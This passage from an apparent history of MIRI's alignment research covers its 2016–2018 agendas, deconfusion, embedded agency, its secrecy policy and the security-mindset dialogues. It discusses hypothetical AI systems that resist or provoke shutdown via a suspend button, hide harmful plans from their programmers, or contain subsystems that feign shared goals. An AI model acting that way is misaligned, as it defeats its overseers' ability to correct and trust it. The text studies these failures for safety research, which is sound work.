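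They did not settle a second claim of Christiano's, about "capability amplification". By this he meant getting a more capable reasoner out of many copies of a weaker one, such as a person with a short time to think, by dividing a task among them. He argued that anyone who solved MIRI's problems would also have solved this one, because both require breaking thought into small steps. MIRI's steps have to be simple enough for a chip, such as one step of logical deduction, while his only have to be simple enough for a person. Dai didn't see how this followed. MIRI's solution might be to search exhaustively for whatever scores highest on one's utility function, and a person without a utility function couldn't use that.

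Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted an earlier exchange to show how far apart the two sides were. Christiano put the chance that his overall approach could work at about 50–50, and described MIRI's view as "obviously not". He thought people should try the easy approaches extensively before rallying behind a very hard one. Bensinger answered that they disagreed partly about which approaches looked easy. By the usual standards of computer science and economics, MIRI found its own problems less daunting than Christiano's chain of AIs that train each other.

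Dai had shown that Dewey's 75% estimate rested on an approach that few people had scrutinized and nobody had tested in practice. Dewey had raised much the same doubts himself, so this was more a reason to be less confident in the estimate than a reason to prefer HRAD. MIRI's best reply would have been to explain in writing why Christiano's approach must fail, but as Christiano understood it, MIRI's argument for this was complicated and subtle.

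### How much confidence could either approach give?

One reader wondered whether the two sides had different goals. The reader suggested that only logic and mathematics allow extremely high certainty, so perhaps HRAD could bring the risk of catastrophe close to zero, while learning from people could only reduce it. Bensinger said that this played no part in MIRI's choice of research. Dewey didn't accept the contrast, because he expected every approach he knew, including HRAD, to fall "pretty far short" of the certainty of a proof. He thought each aimed for a basic explanation of why a certain design should be aligned, and enough theory and experiment to show that the real system works as explained. He granted that successful HRAD would probably make it easier to cover part of the gap with formal arguments.

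Those two components closely match the two halves of formal understanding in MIRI's agenda, and Dewey had the strongest doubts about the second. HRAD might explain an ideal agent very well, but designers would still need grounds for believing that a trained system resembles it, and he had found nobody who had provided such grounds for any system. Learning to reason from humans starts with a vaguer explanation but applies it to a kind of machine that people build.

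Another reader, Tobias, thought the choice might depend on how suddenly advanced AI arrives. A more principled method seems safer if people get only one attempt, whereas gradual progress would let them test, fail and try again. Dewey was not ready to concede that HRAD was the more principled of the two approaches. He thought they differed in which parts of a system's behaviour people specify by hand and which they set it up to learn. Even with one attempt, he favoured a system that people could correct. He worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would be riskier, because people would depend on the theorists having noticed every important problem.

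## What did MIRI mean by deconfusion?

When Dewey published his doubts in July 2017, MIRI was already changing its research. In 2016 it had planned to divide its time between HRAD and a second agenda about machine learning systems, which Dewey thought HRAD wouldn't fit. The second agenda was now lapsing, and new, mostly private work was replacing it. In November 2018 MIRI gave the new work and HRAD a common purpose, which it called "deconfusion".

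### The machine-learning agenda

In July 2016 MIRI announced that it would spend about half of its time on its second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues. The paper sets HRAD aside and takes up value specification and error tolerance, the other two branches of the 2014 agenda. It gives the example of asking a powerful learning system for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The operators might approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not of a plan to spread robotic laboratories across the world at the expense of the biosphere.

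Taylor and colleagues listed eight problems. Several were about limiting what a system does, such as by penalising side effects or making it stop once it has achieved its goal well enough. Others were about supervision, such as how to train a system to help its overseer judge its work. The list also included the diamond problem again, now posed as how to give a system goals about the world instead of about its own sensors.

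The problem MIRI called inductive ambiguity identification shows how high it set the standard. MIRI retold the tank story with every Soviet tank photographed in sunshine and every American tank under cloud. It wanted a classifier that would notice the gap in its examples and ask about it. A technique called active learning already does something similar, keeping every rule that fits the examples and asking a person about cases on which the rules disagree. One labelled picture of an American tank in sunshine would eliminate the rule "sunny means Soviet". But the theory of active learning usually assumes either a very simple set of rules or new cases that resemble the old ones, and neither assumption holds for a capable system operating in the real world.

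Another technique, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues considered that insufficient, because the set would miss the right answer about 500 times in 10,000 decisions. They wanted guarantees that a system would make "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. Although they were now studying a new kind of machine, they still wanted something close to the assurance that Yudkowsky had sought from proof.

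The agenda lasted about a year. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of the four people who wrote the agenda, had left. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) described the problems as highly important but "less obviously tractable" than its other research. One likely reason is that it was hard to say what a solution would look like. Researchers on logical uncertainty had a list of properties that good probabilities should have, and could check a proposal against it. Nobody had a comparable list for "minimal side effects", because almost anything a powerful system does has many effects, and which ones matter depends on what people care about.

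### A change of plan in 2017

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) said that its senior staff now thought AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected. Part of the evidence was AlphaGo, which had surpassed the best professional Go players within months. MIRI thought the program contained no large conceptual advance, and concluded that existing techniques could be scaled up with surprisingly few obstacles. Its researchers still disagreed about dates, but on average they thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier.

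MIRI added that the earlier AGI arrived, the likelier it was to resemble current machine learning. MIRI was also relatively pessimistic that anyone could align advanced AI without new methods more principled than the machine learning of the time. If both are true, the most urgent task is to find such methods quickly, although the first claim alone seems to favor keeping the machine-learning agenda. In 2017 MIRI began exploring new directions that it called very preliminary, and kept them private at least until late that year. By December it had hired its first two engineers for them, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton (MIRI, 2017).

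### Infinity, electricity and rockets

In a November 2018 MIRI update, Nate Soares defined deconfusion as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The update is the fullest account of the new work. Several staff wrote it, and MIRI published it under Soares's name with his endorsement.

Soares's main example was infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to show that 8 equals 0. Soares thought that even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in the same way. In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor supplied clearer concepts. On his account, two collections have the same size if one can pair off their members with nothing left over. Suppose one adds eight letters to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. One can pair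 the letters with the numbers 1 to 8, and each original number *n* with *n* + 8. Every member of both collections then has a partner, so adding the letters has not changed the size.

Subtracting infinity has no single answer. Removing all the numbers from the collection of numbers and letters leaves the eight letters, removing everything leaves nothing, and removing only the even numbers leaves infinitely many things. So Cantor's concepts answer one of the child's questions and show what is wrong with the other. Soares understood this at twenty, though he was not as good a mathematician as Cantor, because once somebody has removed a confusion, other people can learn the result.

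Soares also described how Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic phenomena by relying on an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and, in Soares's telling, expressed it in three lines. Maxwell's 1865 paper in fact had twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside and others later condensed. The history still supports Soares's point that a researcher can have mostly correct ideas long before anyone can state them precisely, and that a field grows much faster once someone does.

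For AI, Soares recalled conversations from 1998 about its risks, in which serious people said that the economy was already superintelligent, or that one could just unplug a dangerous machine. Twenty years later, he wrote, a 14-year-old could skip those arguments by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This example is weaker than the other two because anyone can check Cantor's pairing, but only someone who accepts Bostrom's arguments would agree that people now think more clearly about AI risk.

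Soares thought the ideas of "optimisation" and of "aiming" an AI were still as confused as the idea of infinity was in 1700. He gave the example of Deep Blue, which nobody expects to take over the world however much computing power it gets, because it reasons only about a chessboard. A dangerous system would have to be "reasoning about the real world", but Soares could not say exactly what this means. It can't require a correct physical theory, since ancient people reasoned about the world without one. It might mean having a small internal representation of all of reality, but then one has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts and a representation of a chessboard doesn't.

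He therefore denied that solving MIRI's problems would directly tell anyone how to build an aligned AGI. The purpose was to resolve confusion so that future AGI developers would have "an unobstructed view of the problem".

Yudkowsky had illustrated this in October 2018 with *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a world that has rockets but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Most people there assume that one reaches the Moon by pointing a rocket at it and steering. A researcher thinks nobody yet understands the question. She is trying to work out how fast one would have to fire a cannonball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth without ever landing.

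In our world this is a short calculation. A ball moving at speed *v* in a circle of radius *R* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*R*, and gravity supplies an acceleration of *g*, so

*v* = √(*gR*) ≈ √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

Gunners don't need this number, but the calculation shows that an orbiting object is falling and keeps missing the ground, and nobody can plan a route to the Moon without that idea. Yudkowsky meant the puzzles about Newcomb's boxes or the digits of π to play the same role for AI. The dialogue explains MIRI's motive well, but it gives little evidence that intelligence has laws as compact as gravity's. Soares wrote that most of his colleagues did not expect a solution to alignment to be nearly as concise as calculus.

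While pursuing deconfusion, MIRI still wanted assurance about the finished machine. In its December 2017 strategy, MIRI worked backwards from a good long-term future to what somebody could do now. It expected success to depend on a careful project with a "strong white-boxed system understanding". The developers would be able to say which problem each part of their AGI was working on and how the parts interacted. They would also state and check the assumptions behind that account, and reject any change that made it impossible to give. This would be feasible only if leading researchers chose understandable designs early, because MIRI expected most other designs to take years to align afterwards, if they could be aligned at all. MIRI's own research was supposed to help researchers make that choice.

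This requirement is at least as strict as the second half of the formal understanding Soares and Fallenstein asked for in 2014. So by 2018 MIRI had kept its standard for the machine but described its own contribution more modestly.

### Embedded agency

Outsiders could read one part of the work in full, the introduction to "embedded agency" that Demski and Garrabrant had written by November 2018. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to contrast it with an outside agent. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and is made of the same material as everything else in it. Hutter's AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand agents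 like Emmy equally well.

MIRI divided the subject into four problems, which it regarded as aspects of a single one. According to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), most of the earlier topics fit into these four. Decision theory kept its name, while logical uncertainty and naturalized induction became "embedded world-models". "Robust delegation" covered Vingean reflection and most of the work on value specification and error tolerance. The fourth problem, "subsystem alignment", was new.

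For decision theory, they used a puzzle that looks trivial. An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one where *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

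1. Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is also true. The agent does not take the $10, and in logic a false statement implies anything.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent's own theory can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

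The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that the $10 is worth nothing, and the proof is valid only because the agent rejects the $10. Making the agent somewhat uncertain about its own behaviour doesn't necessarily help. An agent might be nearly sure that it will turn left, and believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to be disastrous, so it always turns left, even though turning right wouldn't cause the damage.

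Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted that their own theory had a gap about actions an agent won't take. Demski and Garrabrant used the puzzle because this gap appears even when the agent knows everything else about the situation. They were not predicting that intelligent machines will leave $10 notes on the table.

Embedded world-models concern an agent too small to hold an exact picture of its surroundings. One difficulty, which the 2014 agenda had not emphasised, is how to combine coarse and fine descriptions of the same world. Everything people value, such as friends or tables, belongs to coarse descriptions, and people keep their values when physicists revise the fine ones. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to know how an agent could also keep its values through such revisions. Kaj Sotala had said in 2015 that a real system would have to do something similar.

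In robust delegation, an agent has to hand its goals to a more capable successor. One danger is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measures once somebody optimises for it. In the mildest version, the measure is noisy. Suppose a test score is the sum of ability and luck, each following a bell curve of the same width. Someone who scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points above average in ability, so an employer who hires the top scorer and expects the full 20 will be disappointed. A careful employer can correct for this, but other versions are harder to correct, such as when candidates try to beat the test.

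Subsystem alignment is about conflict inside an agent. An agent that wants to save the world may need money and create a part of itself that cares only about making money. That part may then propose plans that look profitable and harmless but would destroy the world to make more money. Such conflict can also arise by accident. When a program searches a large enough space of possible solutions, it may choose one that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. If that goal differs from the program's, the solution still has an incentive to appear to share the program's goal.

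Demski and Garrabrant describe an argument between a programmer and a theorist about whether such models matter for real software. The programmer complains that nobody could ever run the theorist's model. The theorist answers that it helps people understand something that also happens in programs they can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but they admit that an impossible model can be too unlike the real thing, and they think AIXI has this flaw. Their own agents that search for proofs may have it too, since trained neural networks don't choose their actions by finding proofs. The objection doesn't apply to the problem of subsystems, because training a neural network is a search through a very large space of possible solutions.

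### The private directions

Soares disclosed less about the new research that ran alongside this. It came from separate ideas that Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares had, and Fallenstein had begun its predecessor about three years earlier. The researchers built software to test their intuitions. Their most ambitious aim was to find new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent.

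Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights to reduce its error. It works on a huge range of tasks, but nobody designs the reasoning that results. Soares feared that such a process could produce a capable system whose goal was not the one it was trained for. He compared it to evolution, which selected people only for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. MIRI wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. Soares did not claim that it would be as fast or as easy to use, and he said it would not handle tasks like sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

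The team was also trying to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet tested in code. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that checks that a program's pieces fit together before running it. For example, a function that expects a list of numbers can't receive a sentence. They also thought about their code in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that treats such checks as a kind of proof. That month, MIRI (2018) announced that Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer, had joined.

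Charlie Steiner, a reader, wondered what an alternative to gradient descent would look like. He argued that any model that can recognise a cat will be very complicated, whatever its foundations, but suggested that one might at least build it from reusable pieces small enough for a person to understand. His argument raises a serious difficulty for the programme, because much of the opacity may come from the task rather than from gradient descent. Soares published nothing that would let an outsider tell whether MIRI had an answer. MIRI later dated this engineering-heavy phase to 2017–2020.

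### What would count as success?

Soares acknowledged that progress was hard to show. He wrote that for the moment people would have to recognise deconfusion "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations. His example was logical induction. He was excited about being a little less confused than a few years earlier, more than about any particular algorithm or theorem.

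That is a reasonable criterion, and logical induction meets it, because the earlier failures are on record and anyone can check the theorems, but it is harder to apply in general. Like Yudkowsky before the 2016 review, Soares thought that such results tend to look obvious once stated. He also told potential recruits that they would get clear feedback, because a program either type-checks or doesn't, and a claim either has a proof or doesn't. Such feedback shows that an answer is correct, but not that the question was worth asking, which is what Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted.

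MIRI published one regular measure of its progress, its own ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. For 2016 it had predicted a 1 for Vingean reflection and a 3 each for error tolerance and value specification. It later rated them 4, 1 and 2. After MIRI merged the three into robust delegation, the prediction became a 3 and the result a 4, which looks much more accurate, as MIRI itself pointed out. But the ratings left out any research that MIRI didn't expect to publish soon, so they gave no information about the new directions.

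### Research that stays private

In 2018 MIRI made the previous year's temporary privacy a general policy. It would keep most of its results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because doing so had a specific safety benefit.

Soares's most substantial reason was that nobody can predict what a new concept will make possible. He compared two kinds of mathematical advance. Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of single numbers, so the square root of a number between 2 and 3 is given as between 1.41 and 1.74. It controls rounding errors but doesn't make any computer faster. If alignment insights are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, although knowing it doesn't enable anyone to classify pictures. An insight of that kind could help other people build AGI before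 anyone could align it. Soares couldn't tell in advance which kind MIRI would find. He conceded that the worry matters less if AGI is very close, because new ideas would have little time to affect it.

Soares also gave a psychological reason. Researchers who knew they would publish flinched from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everybody agreed that nothing would leave the room. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares thought outsiders got little from it, since he often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose.

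He expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and would get less criticism from scientists elsewhere. Outsiders working on the same problems would make slower progress, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. There would also be social and practical burdens. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks partly because money was less of a constraint. MIRI expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018, up from $2.1 million in 2017.

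Soares defended the policy by arguing that practical scientists could wait for MIRI to distil its ideas, just as they could skip Faraday's rambling journal and wait for Maxwell's equations. The example is at least as strong an argument against the policy. Maxwell did not work in Faraday's laboratory, and he could distil Faraday's ideas because he had read his published researches. Under MIRI's policy, only its own staff could do the same with its ideas.

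Readers discussed the update on LessWrong, under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). Ben Pace thought privacy by default was "a very bad strategy" for building a research field but made sense for an organisation that cared only about its own progress. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give somebody the idea.

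Donald Hobson thought Soares had forgotten future researchers. He said the people who would make the breakthroughs were probably still students, who learned the subject from MIRI's published work. He suggested putting rough notes online once somebody was confident the notes were safe. A reader called TurnTrout, who planned a dissertation on related problems, said it would be frustrating to spend years duplicating what MIRI already knew.

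John Maxwell, another reader, described how NASA has three teams write programs from the same specification, runs all three, and uses the majority result when the outputs differ. He argued for several independent AI safety teams for the same reason. Privacy helps keep teams independent, but a vote is possible only if everyone can see all the answers.

He also offered a small piece of deconfusion. People in machine learning use "optimisation" for finding the lowest or highest value of a function, he wrote, while MIRI also uses it for an agent that changes its surroundings to suit its preferences. He thought the two had little in common. The distinction is useful for clearly stating the fear that gradient descent, which is optimisation in the first sense, may produce an optimiser in the second. It doesn't explain when this will happen. But one reader made the distinction in a paragraph, which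 suggests that MIRI had something to lose by keeping its half-formed ideas from such readers.

### From less confusion to safer systems

Even if MIRI became less confused, somebody would still have to use what it learned. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that supporters of HRAD often didn't make clear how the results would be used, and that critics sometimes attacked a claim nobody at MIRI had made. They collected four arguments for HRAD, each with its own objections.

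The most modest claim for HRAD is that it has some incidental use. Wei Dai, for example, thought decision theory could help people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures. This is easy to accept, but it doesn't show that anyone should prefer HRAD to other research. If the research speeds up AI in general, that could also outweigh the benefit, and Dai gave this as a reason he stopped working on decision theory.

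The more ambitious argument, from deconfusion, is that people who understand agency better will be able to notice and fix safety problems they would otherwise miss, and that without such understanding they have no hope of aligning advanced AI. The argument doesn't require a finished theory. Richard Ngo objected that research on machine learning can also remove confusion, so HRAD may not be the best way to do it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought there were too many steps between a rough theory and a working system.

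Shah's objection depends on how precise a theory is. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of abstraction on top of it. The theory of electronic switches is precise because engineers can combine switches into logic gates, gates into processors, and processors into computers, and programmers never have to think about switches. An imprecise theory is more like a helpful analogy, which supports one level at most. If MIRI's ideas about agency are imprecise, they may improve a designer's judgement, but nobody can derive a safe design from them.

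A precise theory would allow what Rice and Manheim call precise specification, in which designers build at least one advanced AI from the ground up and understand how it reasons. Shah doubted that MIRI's theories would ever be precise enough. Christiano expected good reasoning to be "messy", which suggests no such theory exists. Dewey doubted that even a precise theory would apply to practical systems.

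The most demanding argument is that a theory could predict roughly how any agent will behave, including one that somebody trained without understanding it. Precise specification requires only that developers understand the one AI they are building. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who claimed that such a theory was possible, although they thought some critics, possibly including Dewey, had assumed that MIRI did. But John Wentworth, an independent researcher, hoped for one. He compared it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule.

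All these arguments except incidental use also depend on the premise that other research is unlikely to be enough. Dewey, however, had put a 75% probability on other research being more promising. Someone could therefore accept everything Soares wrote about confusion and still reasonably give most of the money to other research.

Soares made the argument from deconfusion in 2018, but the private work on new foundations for optimisation looks more like an attempt at precise specification. That work would have been most directly useful if the builders of AGI had adopted MIRI's methods. If they used gradient descent instead, it could have helped only by giving them concepts for understanding a system that MIRI had not designed and expected to be too opaque to align.

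## What did each standard imply about how hard alignment is?

MIRI asked for less mathematical certainty in 2018 than in 2008, and it is easy to take that for growing optimism. It is just as easy to read the doubts of Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano about MIRI's theory as a belief that alignment is not so hard. Both readings treat the difficulty of alignment as a single quantity, but it covers at least four questions:

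- How likely is a catastrophe if people build advanced AI in whatever way comes most easily?
- How much confidence should they have in a system before they run it?
- How much do they have to understand to have that confidence?
- Can they reach that understanding in time?

Something can be very dangerous by default and still be easy to make safe. In 1850 surgeons lost many patients to infection, but the remedy was simple once they knew about germs.

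The table gives the answers that each position implies. Nobody set them out this way at the time, so some entries are inferences.

| Position | Failure by default | Confidence needed | Understanding needed | Reachable in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provably Friendly AI | Likely, because builders mistake luck for understanding | Enough for goals to survive a huge number of rewrites | A design that allows a machine-checked proof of each rewrite | Unclear, since Yudkowsky had only a sketch of a method |
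| HRAD | Almost certain | Justified confidence, short of certainty | A formal account of the problem and of why the design solves it | Uncertain, so theorists should start early |
| Deconfusion | Very likely, above all with opaque designs | About the same as for HRAD | An account of what each part of the system does, and first the concepts to state the problem | More doubtful, since AGI might come sooner |
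| Dewey | A serious danger, with no figure attached | Well short of a proof | An explanation of why the design should be aligned, backed by experiment | More likely by learning from people than through HRAD |
| Christiano | A serious danger, with several chances to recover | Enough to trust the system to ask and to accept correction | How to train and oversee the system | About even odds that his approach would work |

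MIRI's demands for proof changed a great deal over the decade, while its expectation of failure hardly moved.

### Less proof, as much alarm

In June 2015, half a year after the agenda replaced proof with formal understanding, Soares answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that the default path led "almost entirely" to unfriendly AI and that he saw few ways to win. People might build an aligned AGI powerful enough to stop misaligned systems from improving themselves explosively, or they might coordinate globally on a very large scale. He thought both would be hard, but that building the AGI was slightly more promising.

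He also accepted that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring AGI closer. He would rather have ten years that ended with systems built on solid foundations than twenty years with nineteen spent on hacks and one on patches. His willingness to give up ten years to avoid the hacks suggests that he didn't expect them to work.

MIRI's *Why AI Safety?*, an undated summary of its case, takes the same view. Alignment "could easily turn out to be many times harder than AI itself", and only a small fraction of possible designs are ones that anyone could align. MIRI was much less sure about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and thought it could be 15 years away or 150.

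By November 2018, MIRI thought nobody could yet state the problem precisely, but Soares's comparison with infinity suggests that the problem might look far easier once somebody did. Yudkowsky had made a similar remark in 2016 about the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty an agent has in trusting a successor that uses equally strong mathematics. It seemed to him that a textbook from 200 years in the future would get past it in one line.

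A problem of this kind is hard to solve, though the solution is easy to use once found. The work is also nearly impossible to schedule, because the length of the answer doesn't indicate how long people will take to find it. Yudkowsky pointed out that when a textbook cites an equation and then a slightly modified version published ten years later, the modification took ten years. He said he would be ecstatic to learn that AI was eighty years away.

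### Why Yudkowsky expected failure

In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford University, Yudkowsky (2016) asked whether someone who could formally specify any preferences for an arbitrarily smart agent could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript, describes a similar task borrowed from the film *Fantasia*. A robot has to fill a cauldron, and scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't.

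This score leaves out everything else people care about, such as whether the workshop floods. The robot also never has a reason to stop, because one more bucket can always slightly raise the probability that the cauldron is full.

A designer might penalize the robot for its impact on the world. If the penalty counts the things that an action affects, it works until the robot learns about gravity and concludes that every movement affects every particle that light can reach. All actions then carry the same penalty, so the penalty no longer discourages any of them. The designer might instead measure how far things end up from where they would have been if the robot had done nothing. A robot that cures a patient's cancer then has a reason to make sure the patient dies anyway.

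Adding a button that suspends the robot raises a different difficulty. If the robot expects to score more by filling the cauldron, it will keep people away from the button, and if it expects to score more by suspending itself, it will provoke them into pressing it. So the designer adds a constant to the score for suspension:

*θ* = max E[*U*_normal] − max E[*U*_suspend]

Here E stands for expected value, and *θ* offsets the difference between the best scores the robot can expect from the cauldron and from suspension. If those scores are 0.95 and 1, *θ* is −0.05 and the robot has no preference. But the correction also cancels any effect that the robot's actions have on its expected score after suspension. The robot therefore plans as though nobody will ever press the button, and has no reason to keep the button connected or to build helpers that respond to it. Yudkowsky called the problem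 open.

He then explained why testing and patching would not be enough. Statistics from drawing balls out of one barrel are worthless for predicting draws from another, and in the same way, tests of an AI don't show how it will behave once it is smarter than its testers. In his example, an AI that wants people to smile proposes to inject them with heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. The AI later becomes smarter and finds a way to make people's brains produce natural opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. By then it may also understand that its programmers would object, and hide the plan.

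He drew three comparisons from this. Alignment is hard in the way rocketry is, because extreme stress breaks parts that hold up in ordinary use. As with a space probe, one mistake may put a system out of reach of repair. And as in cryptography, something intelligent may search for holes in the safeguards, though here it would be the designers' own machine.

Yudkowsky specified which assumptions these disasters need. Some need an AI that can model its programmers, and some need one too smart for people to switch off. Most of them don't depend on the assumption that most people dispute, that AI will gain abilities very quickly. That seems right about the likelihood of failure, but speed matters a great deal for whether people can learn enough in time, because slow gains would give them a series of smaller failures to study.

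The talk shows convincingly that in 2016 nobody could write down a safe goal for even a trivial task. But its goals are all formulas that a designer wrote by hand, so it is weaker evidence about a system that learns what its user would approve of. Christiano relied on this difference when he argued that a rough picture of human wishes would be good enough. The heroin case also applies to systems that learn from approval, since an overseer who disapproves of one plan at a time is also patching.

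### Security as a model

In November 2017 Yudkowsky turned the comparison with cryptography into two dialogues. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a conversation between Coral, a computer security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who wonders why security needs its own specialists.

Coral answers with the example of a program that takes one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, and so has 2^8000 possible inputs, about 10^2408. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, a random input has about one chance in 10^2308 of doing so. Testing a billion random inputs a second for the age of the universe would cover fewer than 10^27, so random testing will never find the flaw, though someone who understands the program may find it in an afternoon. Coral adds that the search for bad inputs matters whether or not a person carries it out. The same concern applies to AI because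 a powerful AI would also search through possibilities that its makers never considered.

The dialogue distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from a deeper skill. A programmer worried about theft of the password file may encrypt it and hide the key, then perhaps encrypt the key too. Yudkowsky thought this added little, because an attacker who can read two hidden files can probably read more. The deeper skill is to remove the assumption that nobody can read the file. The computer stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, and checks a login by scrambling what the user types. A thief who copies the file still can't log in. Coral, one of the speakers, says that a system's security rests on a story about why it is safe, and that this story should depend on as few assumptions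 as possible.

Outside the dialogue, Yudkowsky applied this to AGI. When someone told him that an AGI was unlikely to gain power overnight, he answered that it shouldn't be anyone's job to guess the speed. He wanted designers to make the system suspend itself after a certain amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, so that the design is safe at any speed. More generally, he held that no AGI should run a search that would hurt people if it found something, even if its designers expect it to find nothing.

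This is good advice, but it is hard to follow without the kind of understanding MIRI wanted. A designer can rule out harmful searches only if she can tell what her system is searching for. She can't learn that just by inspecting a system that someone trained without understanding its reasoning.

Amber returns in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), having invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. The company plans to think about security after it has a working prototype. Coral replies that nobody can add robustness afterwards, and that a careful project would take at least two years longer or 50% longer, whichever is less, than an incautious one with the same people and tools.

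Amber hopes that good advice could at least raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. Coral thinks effort multiplies the odds instead. If the odds against success are a million to one, advice that improves them fivefold brings them to 200,000 to one, which raises the probability of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance to about 47%.

The calculation explains much of the disagreement about research. People who think a machine-learning project starts near the bottom of the curve see small improvements to it as worthless and look for a different kind of project. Christiano gave his own approach about even odds, which put it on the part of the curve where every improvement counts. But the calculation doesn't establish where AI lies on the curve, and the million-to-one odds are for a fictional company.

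### Replies from people who expected ordinary engineering to go further

One reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* had worked for a firm that advised companies on preventing fraud. The reader agreed that even large companies are bad at this, but doubted that they were making a mistake. In the reader's view, fraud is a small, known share of their costs each year, banks reimburse the victims, and the elaborate precautions experts want would cost more than they save. The reader argued that if the experts were right about the danger to companies, the financial system should be about to collapse.

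Yudkowsky had already granted part of this. Coral says that fixing bugs as they appear can be the best use of limited resources when the software destroys nothing important. So Yudkowsky and the reader agree about ordinary products, but the reader's argument applies to AI only if people can also recover from AI failures. A different reader offered PayPal as a counterexample to the claim that a company must have the right mindset from the start. PayPal hadn't foreseen fraud, and it succeeded largely because it became good at fighting it. This is a strong case for learning from failure, but again only if the failures are survivable.

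Another suggestion was to let people attack a sealed-off version of the drones and pay those who succeed. Someone replied that companies often refuse to pay for bugs that look minor to the person in charge, and that the least careful competitor would still finish first. Bounties also reveal only the flaws that human attackers can find, which is Yudkowsky's second point.

The most encouraging evidence was about the mindset, which Yudkowsky considered rare and perhaps impossible for many people to learn. A reader described a medical equipment company that put an ordinary development manager in charge of security. He hired consultants, attended courses and hacker conferences, and after some years could judge other people's work and recruit real specialists. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that institutions can acquire the skill given years to do it.

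A further reply, aimed at safety researchers, gave the example of a careful engineer who wants to build drones with rotors and asks for help. One group of safety researchers works only on drones with solid-fuel rockets, and another only on drones without mass or friction. The engineer has to build a demonstration to get anyone's attention, just as the careless company does. Dewey had the same worry about HRAD. If the theory doesn't describe the design a careful developer is using, it can't help her make that design safe.

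### Can anyone align a messy AI?

MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to two attempts to say where MIRI and Christiano disagreed. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, had written both in January.

One sets out the reasoning behind HRAD. Taylor distinguished the reasoning in a system that its designers understand from reasoning that arises inside it and that they don't. In AlphaGo, designers understand the search through possible moves and the training method, but not whatever the trained network does to judge a position. Her argument concerns consequentialist reasoning, which means predicting the results of possible actions and choosing between them accordingly, and goes as follows:

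1. The first AI systems able to change the world's course decisively will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. If AI develops as usual, this reasoning won't be in the part that designers understand.
3. So it will be in a part that they don't understand.
4. Reasoning that arises there will probably come with more or less arbitrary goals.
5. So the first such systems will have goals that conflict with people's, and will cause a catastrophe.

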